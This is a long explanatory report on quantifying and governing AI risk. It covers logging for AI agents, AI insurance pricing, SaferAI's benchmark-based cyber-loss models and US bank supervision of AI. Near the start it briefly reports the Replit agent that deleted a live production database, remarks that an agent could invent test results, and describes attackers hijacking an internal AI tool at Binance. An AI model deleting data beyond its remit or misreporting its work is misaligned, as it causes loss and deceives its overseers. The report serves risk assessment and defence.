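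| Record | What it should contain | What it would settle about Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Every system the agent could read or change on that date | Whether Lemkin could have known that the agent had access to live data |
| Tool calls | Each command, its target, its result and the time | Which command deleted the records, and what the agent had seen just before |
| Approvals | Who approved what, and what the screen showed them | Whether anyone had authorised the deletion |
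| Model version | The model, its standing instructions and its settings | Whether an update came before the trouble on July 17 |
| Time of harm | When data first changed, and when someone restored it | Whether a faster alarm would have helped |

Logs often don't record when harm occurred. Suppose a company wants to add an alarm that stops the agent after three failed queries. It looks through old logs and finds a session with three failed queries and a deleted table. The alarm would have prevented the deletion only if the table was deleted after the third failure. If the log notes only "table deleted" at the end of the session, the company can't tell whether that was the case, and collecting more such logs won't help. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, conclude that organisations have to plan in advance what evidence they will need to approve a change to an agent.

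The platform should write the log, because an agent that invents test results could also invent a record of its actions. Common formats make logging easier. Boston and colleagues note that OpenTelemetry, a widely used logging standard, now defines how to record model calls and agent operations, and that proposals would extend it to tool calls. The log must also be stored where neither the agent nor an intruder can alter it, as an incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance showed this autumn.

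### Binance, and where to put it in the risk register

Around October 29, 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the exchange closed for several days and used its reserves to replace the stolen coins. Security firms say about $3 billion has been frozen. Binance first blamed an engineer's laptop, then found "additional points of breach". The attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, which made the investigation harder.

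Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

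An entry for "AI errors" in a risk register would not have covered this, because its estimate would come from how often the tool makes mistakes in normal use. Attackers search for the one input that works and then use it where the most money is. An entry for "manipulation of an AI tool by an attacker" is closer, but if the AI team owns it, the team may consider only what the tool could say or do and overlook the systems the tool connects to.

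The AI tool probably fits best under an entry that any exchange should already have for theft of customers' assets by someone who gains privileged access. The company then lists the tool as a way in, next to laptops and stolen passwords, and the head of security owns the whole entry. This also prevents the company from counting the same $6 billion twice. Replit's incident had no attacker, so it belongs under loss of live data, alongside careless employees and failed disks. In both entries, the largest possible loss depends on what the AI tool has permission to access.

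### What an insurer would cover

A company can keep the residual risk or pay an insurer to take some of it, but its existing policies may not cover much. Standard US general liability policies cover injury and damage to physical property, which they usually define to exclude electronic data. SaaStr's loss would therefore have come under a cyber policy, or under Replit's professional liability insurance if SaaStr had made a claim against Replit. Binance's loss would have come under crime or cyber cover.

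Many older policies don't mention AI, so after a loss the insurer and the policyholder are left to argue about whether it is covered. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related losses explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Because the exclusions are optional, a risk officer has to read the company's own policy, including its definition of generative AI, which might cover a small feature inside ordinary office software.

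Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for AI that performs worse than promised. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a liability policy backed by underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. It was designed to pay when a tool performed worse than it had at its initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy might not cover a single wrong answer about a bereavement fare, because a chatbot that is 95% accurate is expected to make some mistakes. The deployer would have to budget for those itself.

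Insurers need some evidence before they agree to cover an agent. In 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published AIUC-1, one attempt to standardise that evidence. It sets requirements for data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and certification includes technical tests of the agent. A customer like SaaStr would want to know whether those tests cover the permissions the agent will have in the customer's account, since a certificate for the agent in general would not reveal a shared database.

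Companies that sell insurance or certificates have a reason to present them as proof of safety. A certificate is evidence that an agent passed certain tests on a certain date. An insurer's willingness to sell a policy shows that it expects to profit at that price, with those exclusions and that payout limit. Neither shows that certified agents cause fewer losses. To show that, an insurer would have to publish claims per year for certified and uncertified companies with similar agents, and account for careful companies being more likely to seek certification.

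### Building a premium

A premium starts with the expected loss, which is the frequency of claims multiplied by their average cost. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI agents. Each has a 1% chance of a claim a year, and the average claim costs $200,000. The insurer needs $2,000 from each company, or $2 million in total, to pay the claims of an average year. It must also add its expenses and the cost of holding capital for a bad year to the premium.

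Both inputs are hard to estimate for AI agents. If the insurer has seen three claims in 2,000 company-years, the best estimate of the frequency is 0.15% a year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.44%. At $200,000 a claim, the expected annual loss is then between about $60 and $880 per company. Public lists of incidents don't narrow this range. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), number 1152 in the AI Incident Database, reproduces a news report of the Replit case, but the database doesn't count the agents that ran without failing, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Past claims also become less relevant whenever a developer replaces its model.

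The cost of a claim depends heavily on the client's own safeguards, such as backups. Lemkin got the data back, so a claim might have covered a few days of work. Without a working backup, the same command could have forced him to rebuild about 2,400 records and compensate anyone who relied on them. An underwriter would therefore learn more about that cost from watching a client restore a backup than from the model's benchmark scores.

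Correlation is the extent to which clients' losses tend to happen together. If the 1,000 companies' losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 19 in a year is below 1 in 200. Nineteen claims cost $3.8 million, so the insurer needs $1.8 million of capital beyond the cost of the expected claims. If investors want an 8% return on that capital, each client pays an extra $144.

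Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model. Each has a 0.5% chance of a loss from its own mistakes. There is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty update causes losses at 500 of them at once. A company's overall chance of a loss is still about 1%, and the expected claims are still about $2 million. But a one-in-200 year now costs around $100 million, and the same 8% return on capital adds about $7,900 to each premium.

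Normally an insurer reduces its uncertainty by signing up more clients. If σ is the standard deviation of one client's annual loss, N is the number of clients and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, then the standard deviation of the average loss per client is:

σ × √((1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N)

In this example, σ is about $19,900. With 1,000 independent clients, ρ is zero and the result is about $630. With the shared model, ρ is about 0.25 and the result is about $9,900. Adding another 9,000 clients who use the same model would reduce the $9,900 by only about $10, because they would all be exposed to the same update.

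An insurer can limit this exposure by covering clients that use different models, though their failures may still overlap. It can also buy reinsurance or set lower payout limits for events that affect many clients at once. A policy might pay up to $1 million for an agent's error at one company but only $100,000 if the same faulty update hits hundreds. A deployer that depends on a popular model should check for such a clause before counting the full $1 million as a control. It should also ask how it would keep working if it lost the agent on the same day as its competitors and perhaps its suppliers.

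## SaferAI's cyber risk models: from a benchmark score to an annual loss

Insurers have few past claims involving AI agents. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried instead to base loss estimates on what AI systems can do. In December 2025 it published nine models of cyberattacks. Each uses an AI system's benchmark scores to estimate how much money attackers using the system would cost their victims worldwide in a year.

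Developers of the most advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer applies safeguards chosen in advance. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists the few cyber thresholds that contain numbers. Meta's threshold includes discovering vulnerabilities that would take human experts a month or more to find. The start-up Magic's is a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack.

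*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) objects that this practice never measures the risk itself. When a model crosses a threshold and its developer adds safeguards, the developer can't tell how much harm the safeguards prevent, or whether they are enough. Tests also tend to examine one ability at a time, while a real attack needs several together.

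A risk threshold limits the harm instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The developer xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but a full risk threshold would also set a maximum probability for such an event.

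Capability thresholds still have several advantages. A developer can test a model before release without guessing how many criminals will use it, and two testers can agree on whether it passed. Developers can also apply a cheap safeguard without first estimating the harm precisely. But developers in the EU will also need a way to estimate risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's Code of Practice asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

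### Six steps and one formula

SaferAI's method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The nine scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate a baseline, the annual loss if attackers got no significant help from AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurements that can serve as indirect evidence about the factors.
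5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that reached a given level on the indicators.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

For the indicators, the researchers examined 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. The formula in the second step extends the airline's expected-loss calculation to attackers:

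annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The number of attackers and the number of attempts are separate because AI might draw in new criminals or let existing ones work faster.

### Ransomware against a small company

The most detailed example concerns criminal groups of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. They look for companies with 75 to 250 employees and a flaw in an internet-facing system. They copy a company's files, encrypt its systems and demand money to restore the systems and keep the files private.

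Murray and colleagues had to estimate the number of groups from scattered reports. They started with about 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who pay a larger gang a share of the ransom to use its software, and assumed that 200 were groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies this small, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten.

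They assumed that each group makes 200 attempts a year, for a total of 2,000. To succeed, an attempt has to get through every step in the table below. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The last column shows how many of the 2,000 attempts remain after each step.

| Step | What the attacker must do | Chance of success | Attempts remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
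| Initial access | Get in through the flawed system | 60% | 1,200 |
| Execution | Run malicious code | 50% | 600 |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% | 420 |
| Discovery | Find the valuable systems and files | 85% | 357 |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 232 |
| Collection | Gather files worth stealing | 90% | 209 |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with the malware | 90% | 188 |
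| Exfiltration | Copy the files out | 85% | 160 |
| Impact | Encrypt systems and disable backups | 80% | 128 |

The chance of getting through all nine is 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 for recovery and, on average, $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay about $550,000. The total is $815,000, which the researchers rounded to $0.8 million:

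10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The model counts a loss only when an attack completes every step. In the table, 160 attackers copy the files out and 128 of them go on to encrypt the systems. The model counts no loss from the other 32, although each has stolen a company's data.

The figure of 200 attempts is also open to question. The researchers' historical sources suggest three or four successful attacks a year per gang member, or about 35 for a group of ten. The researchers divided 35 by an assumed success rate of 10% to get 350 attempts. At their own rate of 6.4%, the group would need about 550. They settled on 200 mainly because of how much work ten people could manage, but at 6.4% that gives only about 13 successes a year. With 35 successes per group, the baseline would be about $280 million instead of $102 million.

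### Adding AI

As an invented example, suppose that AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, the attempts per attacker by 1.4, the chance that an attempt succeeds by 1.2 and the damage per successful attack by 1.1.

1.5 × 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 2.8

Together, four modest increases nearly triple the loss, from $102 million to about $283 million. A test that measured only one of the four would miss most of that rise.

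SaferAI calculates how much each factor contributed using Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among factors that act together. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. The extra attackers account for 40% of the rise, the extra attempts for 33%, the better chance of success for 18% and the greater damage for 9%.

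A developer can use an estimate like this, unlike a capability threshold, to work out how strong its safeguards need to be. In this example, AI adds about $181 million a year in losses. If a regulator allowed it to add no more than $50 million, the safeguards would have to prevent about 72% of the added loss.

However, replacing 13 successes per group with 35 changed the total by as much as all the invented effects of AI combined. This is a reason to compare the losses with and without AI as a ratio, since an error in the baseline number of gangs affects both equally. The ratio's accuracy then depends on the experts' estimates of what AI changes.

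### Asking the experts

The Delphi method collects expert judgement in rounds. Experts first estimate on their own, then compare their reasons and estimate again. This lets them learn from one another and makes it harder for one confident speaker to decide the result.

In SaferAI's version, an expert might estimate how likely a gang would be to spread through a company's network if the gang's AI could solve Cybench puzzles up to a certain difficulty. The expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. The ransomware scenario has ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 judgements and then revise them. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

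The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Some experts expected AI to bring in new gangs. Others replied that technical skill isn't the main barrier to becoming an affiliate, since the LockBit gang had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin.

Some of the answers were odd. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should arguably have given wider ranges, but some did this consistently and others hardly at all.

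Because expert time was scarce, human experts estimated the effects of AI for only this one scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with the human ones. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

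Nobody knows which group was more accurate. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the people did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because five experts simulated by one model are likely to share its mistakes. They also sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less, an error that people mostly avoided. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of how to evaluate such panels, cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

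### Combining the estimates

SaferAI puts the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point represents an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities depend on which others. In this network, arrows run from the benchmark results to the factors, and from each step of the attack to the next. The experts therefore estimate the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before, which makes it reasonable to multiply the chances.

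The network can also represent alternative routes. An attacker might gain administrator rights either by exploiting a flaw or by stealing a password. If the first works 30% of the time, the second works 40% of the time, and the two are independent, an attacker who can try both has a 58% chance of succeeding with at least one (1 − 0.7 × 0.6).

The last step is Monte Carlo sampling, or calculating the result many times with different random inputs. Each time, the computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. One draw might be 5 gangs making 120 attempts each, with a 2% chance of success and $0.6 million in damage per success, for a loss of $7.2 million. Another might be 25 gangs making 300 attempts each, with a 10% chance of success and $1 million in damage per success, for a loss of $750 million. Because each draw uses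 only one expert's ranges, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high totals. Mixing experts within a draw would partly cancel out their differences and make the result look more certain than it is.

The ransomware scenario gave these annual losses after 100,000 draws using the simulated experts. "Saturated" means the AI can reliably solve the hardest task SaferAI chose from each benchmark.

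| AI available to attackers | 5% of draws were below | Most likely value | 5% of draws were above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Saturated benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

The baseline of $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million with AI is the peak of a lopsided simulated distribution. These two methods can give very different results even with the same inputs. With October 2025 AI, multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps gives an 11% chance of success, but the most likely value in the simulation is 1.6%. The similar dollar figures therefore don't show that AI made almost no difference. A fair comparison would need a simulated baseline.

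The range shows how unsure the estimators are about the average annual loss, and doesn't include variation from one year to the next. The $1.75 billion is therefore not a loss that the world should expect to exceed one year in twenty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme losses need separate modelling, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of a loss above a given amount.

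### Results from the nine scenarios

With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated loss rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most, proportionally, for amateur phishing, because the simulated experts rated AI as already good at researching victims and writing personalised emails. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

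The estimated loss fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. This may be because the AI of the time would have slowed down or misled skilled attackers, or because of a flaw in the simulated estimates, which often had narrower ranges than the baseline.

A simplified example shows how a narrower range can lower the result. For quantities without a natural upper limit, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anything from 1 to 40, the mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 8–12, the mean falls to 10. The estimated risk drops by about a quarter, although nobody suggested that AI would reduce the number of gangs. The same flaw could have made the increases in the other scenarios too small.

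The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities. That is sensible, but the comparisons need caution too. The human and simulated experts disagreed about the increase in losses due to AI, which is the figure that should hold up even if the baseline is wrong. If one panel estimates that AI adds $100 million a year in losses and the other estimates $1 billion, a regulator with a limit of $500 million would approve the AI model based on the first estimate and restrict it based on the second.

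### From a hacking puzzle to a stolen file

The link between benchmark and harm depends on several assumptions. To convert a score into a level of ability, SaferAI ranks a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and assumes that an AI which can solve one task can solve all the easier ones. Real systems are less consistent. On BountyBench, the best system with published results had solved five of the 47 ranked tasks, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. SaferAI added up these positions, which gives 113, and worked out how many tasks, counting up from the easiest, fit within that total. Positions 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. The system had actually failed twelve of those 14 and solved three that were much harder.

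The human experts hadn't assessed task 14, so SaferAI looked for the next easiest task they had assessed and chose one from the program LibreChat. That task is ranked 13th in the paper's text but 16th, above the cut-off, in its table of selected tasks. If the table is right, the next easiest task the experts had assessed was 3rd, and the human estimates are based on a higher ability for the AI of October 2025 than the method allows.

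Neither benchmark covers all the skills an attack needs. SaferAI used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations, although it acknowledges that hacking puzzles are a poor fit. Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at persuading people. The problem is worst for phishing, which had the largest estimated increase even though neither benchmark tests whether an AI can write a convincing email. The simulated experts' estimates must have relied on prior information about AI, so we can learn little from this result about the value of the benchmark scores.

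Other research suggests that these problems are common. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared benchmark questions with the risks named in EU rules and found many questions about false answers but none about evading human oversight. *BenchRisk* (2025) catalogued ways that benchmark results can mislead the people who rely on them. For example, a high score may partly reflect training on the test questions, in which case the AI would help a criminal less than the score implies.

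The scores are over a year old. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that its developer ran, and the best published result on BountyBench was 12.5%. AI has advanced enough since then that the saturated row in the table above is probably the better starting point for today's systems.

Once AI systems saturate the two benchmarks by solving every task, the risk model gives them all the same estimated loss, even if some are far more dangerous than others. That estimate is then best read as a minimum for more capable systems. To estimate their risk more closely, SaferAI would need harder indicators and a new round of expert estimates for each scenario. SaferAI required unsaturated benchmarks for this reason, but a benchmark can become saturated within a few months of being chosen.

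### Numbers that people can argue with

SaferAI's main reply to the charge of false precision is that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may have very different losses in mind. With the ransomware model, one can object that there are 30 gangs rather than ten, and both can see how much this changes the total. The criticisms above, about the number of attempts and the position of a task, are possible only because the researchers published their working.

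There is some evidence that reviewers catch bad numbers. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. However, the test involved only one reviewer, and it doesn't show that the values an expert accepts are right.

The history of nuclear power also supports the argument. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a reactor accident by breaking it into smaller events. Its probabilities were heavily criticised, but it found that apparently minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that had worried regulators. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later started with faults of this kind. The comparison is limited because, as Jackson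 and colleagues point out, engineers can usually specify in advance how a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system. Criminals, unlike reactor parts, also look for another way in when defences improve.

Breaking a risk into factors can hide how a change in one factor affects another. If AI doubles an attack's chance of success, attacks become more profitable and may attract 50% more gangs, which would triple the loss. SaferAI doesn't model this connection. A simpler method is to ask experts to estimate the total loss directly, so that they can consider how attackers and defenders will respond. But each expert may then picture a different attack, and if their estimates differ, nobody can tell which part they disagree about.

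GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026, surveyed experts about larger outcomes. It considered AI that can help attackers develop data-damaging worms, which are programs that spread from one computer to another. If this ability was widely available, the experts' median estimate of the chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total annual damage rose two to five times, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most. It would be worth using both methods on the same scenario, because a large gap between the answers would suggest that the detailed model had left something out.

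Multiplication also fails for attacks that have never happened. If the baseline number of attackers is zero, multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. This matters most for the largest disasters. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, some 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

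### Comparing the models with real losses

Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical model can be proved wrong. If it predicts that damage will rise tenfold and recorded losses barely change, something in it needs correcting. The result of this test would be hard to interpret, because the models estimate what would happen if every attacker in a scenario made full use of AI and could get around any safeguards from the AI's developer, while defenders did nothing new. If losses stay flat, the model may be wrong, criminals may have been slow to adopt AI, or defenders may have kept up.

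According to Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), the frequency of cyber incidents stabilised in a number of markets in 2025, which the insurer attributes to AI-driven detection and better resilience. AI may still have helped attackers, but the finding suggests that a model of total losses has to include defenders, who can use many of the same abilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from a group that represents AI developers, says that companies must also weigh the benefits of AI for defence.

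The average costs in Chubb's report can't be used to test the ransomware scenario either, because they cover many sizes of company and many kinds of breach. The report puts the average cost of a data breach in 2025 at $4.4 million worldwide and more than $10.2 million in the United States. A proper test would require yearly counts of how often similar gangs attacked similar companies and how often they succeeded, along with a record of whether they used AI. Such a test would be hard to run because victims rarely know how many attempts failed, and criminals don't publish that information.

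Newer work has the same gaps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), which models AI-enabled cyber harm, also sets the benefit to defenders at zero. It recommends replacing its provisional figures with data from victim surveys, insurance claims and reports by teams that respond to attacks, and suggests that the incident reports required by EU and Californian law could become a valuable source. In September, Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, still listed validating risk models as one of the field's open problems.

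### What one company would have to add

A company can learn almost nothing about its own risk from a worldwide loss of $102 million, because attacks don't fall on companies at random. If the 128 successful attacks were spread randomly across, say, a million companies of the right size, each company's expected loss would be about $100 a year, too little to justify buying anything. To estimate its own risk, a company has to replace the averages with facts about its own exposure, defences and assets.

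Exposure comes first because the scenario covers only companies with a flaw that the gangs can find. If 4,000 of the million companies have such a flaw, the 2,000 attempts a year average one every two years for each of them, and none for the rest. A company can check whether it has such a flaw by scanning its own internet-facing systems.

The expected loss also depends on an organisation's assets. A manufacturer might lose $3 million if its systems stopped, rather than the average of $815,000. If it has the flaw and typical defences, its expected loss is 0.5 × 6.4% × $3 million, or about $96,000 a year.

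The company can then test its defences against the nine steps. If it divided its network so that attackers could spread only 30% of the time instead of 65%, and kept offline backups that halved the chance of serious disruption, an attempt would succeed 1.5% of the time. The expected loss would fall to about $22,000. That figure still excludes attackers who steal data without encrypting anything. Repairing the flaw would probably be cheaper than either measure, and would take the company out of this scenario until someone found another flaw.

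The organisation would apply SaferAI's estimates of the effect of AI only at this stage, as multipliers. The invented increases from earlier raise the $96,000 to about $266,000 and the $22,000 to about $61,000. The $61,000 may be too high, because the simulated experts thought AI would give attackers little help in crossing a properly divided network. A careful risk officer would use a range for each multiplier and check whether both ends of the range lead to the same choice of controls.

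Many companies could use these numbers in a framework they already have, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). Jackson and colleagues call FAIR the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk. It also combines the frequency of attacks, the target's vulnerability and the size of the loss, using Monte Carlo sampling. Its designers assumed human attackers with fairly stable abilities, so a company would have to revise its inputs more often as AI improves.

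All nine scenarios concern criminals or states who use AI to attack ordinary systems, and none includes an attacker who hijacks one of the victim's own AI tools, as happened at Binance. A company that gives an AI agent access to its payments or records would have to set out the steps of such an attack itself and estimate the chance of each one from the agent's permissions.

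## US bank supervision: placing AI in existing risk categories

A company that estimates its losses from AI has to decide where to record them and who is responsible for them. Banks long ago settled this for most kinds of loss by sorting risks into categories such as credit risk (borrowers don't repay), operational risk (mistakes, fraud and failed systems) and compliance risk (broken rules). Each category has its own staff, limits and reports, and government examiners check them. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, told its examiners to fit AI into these categories instead of treating it as a new one.

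Until then, the closest thing banks had to AI guidance was the 2011 guidance on statistical models. The OCC and two other agencies had replaced it in April 2026, but the new version excluded generative AI and AI agents.

### How a bank checks a model

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what an investment is worth and how much capital to hold. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7, defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. A bank would misuse a sound model if, for example, it applied one built on salaried borrowers to the self-employed.

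A bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, restrictions on its use, its inputs, the people responsible and the dates of past and planned checks. A reviewer with no stake in the result then validates the model. The reviewer examines the design, including why the developer chose each variable and whether the data represent the bank's own customers. Once the model is running, the bank monitors whether its inputs are still accurate and how often staff overrule it. If loan officers often overrule a credit model and turn out to be right, the model probably needs rebuilding.

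The bank also compares the model's predictions with what happened, a check known as back-testing. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 new loans will default within a year, and defaults are independent of one another, the bank should see between about 173 and 227 defaults. If it sees 260, it has to find out why. In practice, defaults rise together in a recession, so a realistic range would be wider, and the bank should choose it before it knows the result.

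The guiding principle is "effective challenge", in which informed, objective people identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, these people need incentives, competence and influence. The model's users can't easily fill this role because they rarely object to errors that benefit them. For example, a lending team paid bonuses for volume is unlikely to complain that a model approves too many loans. An auditor can test for influence by looking for models that the bank changed or rejected because of a reviewer's findings. If reviewers approved all 60 of a bank's models last year without changes, they may have had little influence.

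The agencies also told banks that buy models to require evidence from the supplier about each model's design, test results and limitations, then validate their own use of it against their own outcomes. Banks needed a plan for what they would do if they lost the supplier. A hospital following the same instructions would have tested Epic's first sepsis alert on its own patients before relying on it.

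### Why a language model fits badly

Under the 2011 definition, a model's inputs could be based on judgement, but its output had to be quantitative. A general-purpose language model can fall on either side of that line depending on the prompt. The definition doesn't cover a written summary of a loan application, but if the bank asks the same model to rate the application from 1 to 10, the output is a number that closely resembles a credit score. The agencies wanted banks to control qualitative methods rigorously too, but put them outside the guidance.

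Language models are also harder to validate. A credit model's inputs are labelled, so a reviewer can ask why it uses income and ignores postcodes. A language model has billions of internal numbers with no such labels, and its developer usually discloses little about the training data. The 2011 guidance also expects a bank to prevent anyone from changing a model's code without approval, but the developer of a hosted language model can update or retire it without asking the bank. Back-testing compares a model's output with what happened later, which works for loan defaults, but no later event shows whether a summary was accurate. The bank has to pay people to mark the summaries or use a second model, which makes the kind of errors that testers in Singapore had to correct for.

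The guidance also assumes that the developer starts from a clear purpose. An office assistant built on a language model might have 5,000 users and hundreds of purposes. Listing each purpose as a separate model would give the bank's reviewers more models than they could review, but listing the assistant once would put low-risk uses, such as translating a menu, under the same approval as assessing a borrower.

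A spring 2026 OCC report listed lack of explainability, data poisoning and unsettled validation methods among the challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). But much of the existing approach still works for a language model. A bank can keep an inventory, test the model in its own use, count how often staff overrule the output and give someone the power to block its use. The main gap is the design review, which has no good equivalent.

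### The replacement of April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the new guidance on April 17. The Federal Reserve published it as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that fits the definition | Only complex methods, excluding simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no underlying theory |
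| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mostly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes |
| Bought models | The bank should require evidence and test results from the supplier | The bank should understand the model, though the supplier may withhold code, data or methods |
| Departing from the guidance | All banks should confirm that their practices conform | Not a ground for criticism by itself |
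| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift toward a more flexible, principles-based approach. Regulators can still act against a bank whose poor management of models is unsafe or breaks the law.

A footnote in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agents because they are novel and changing quickly. A bank's existing risk management should guide how it controls them. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a fraud detector that scores card payments. The agencies also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

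The agencies had a sound reason not to apply the 2011 tests to language models, but for the next six months banks had detailed guidance for their older models and almost none for the newer ones. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, a bank can test whether it has filled the gap itself by checking whether it can name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without phoning anyone first.

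### A framework for examiners, not banks

The OCC issued its framework for examiners on November 4, as Bulletin 2026-54. The bulletin refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order from the autumn. The term covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, so it does not indicate how capable a system is. The OCC disclosed that it had used AI to help prepare the document, and that a person had reviewed, edited and approved it.

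Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no requirements for banks and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Risk officers still have good reason to read it because banks can learn from it what examiners may consider, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

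The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components and groups them under six pillars. Two components, human checks and cybersecurity, each come under two pillars.

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human checks, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
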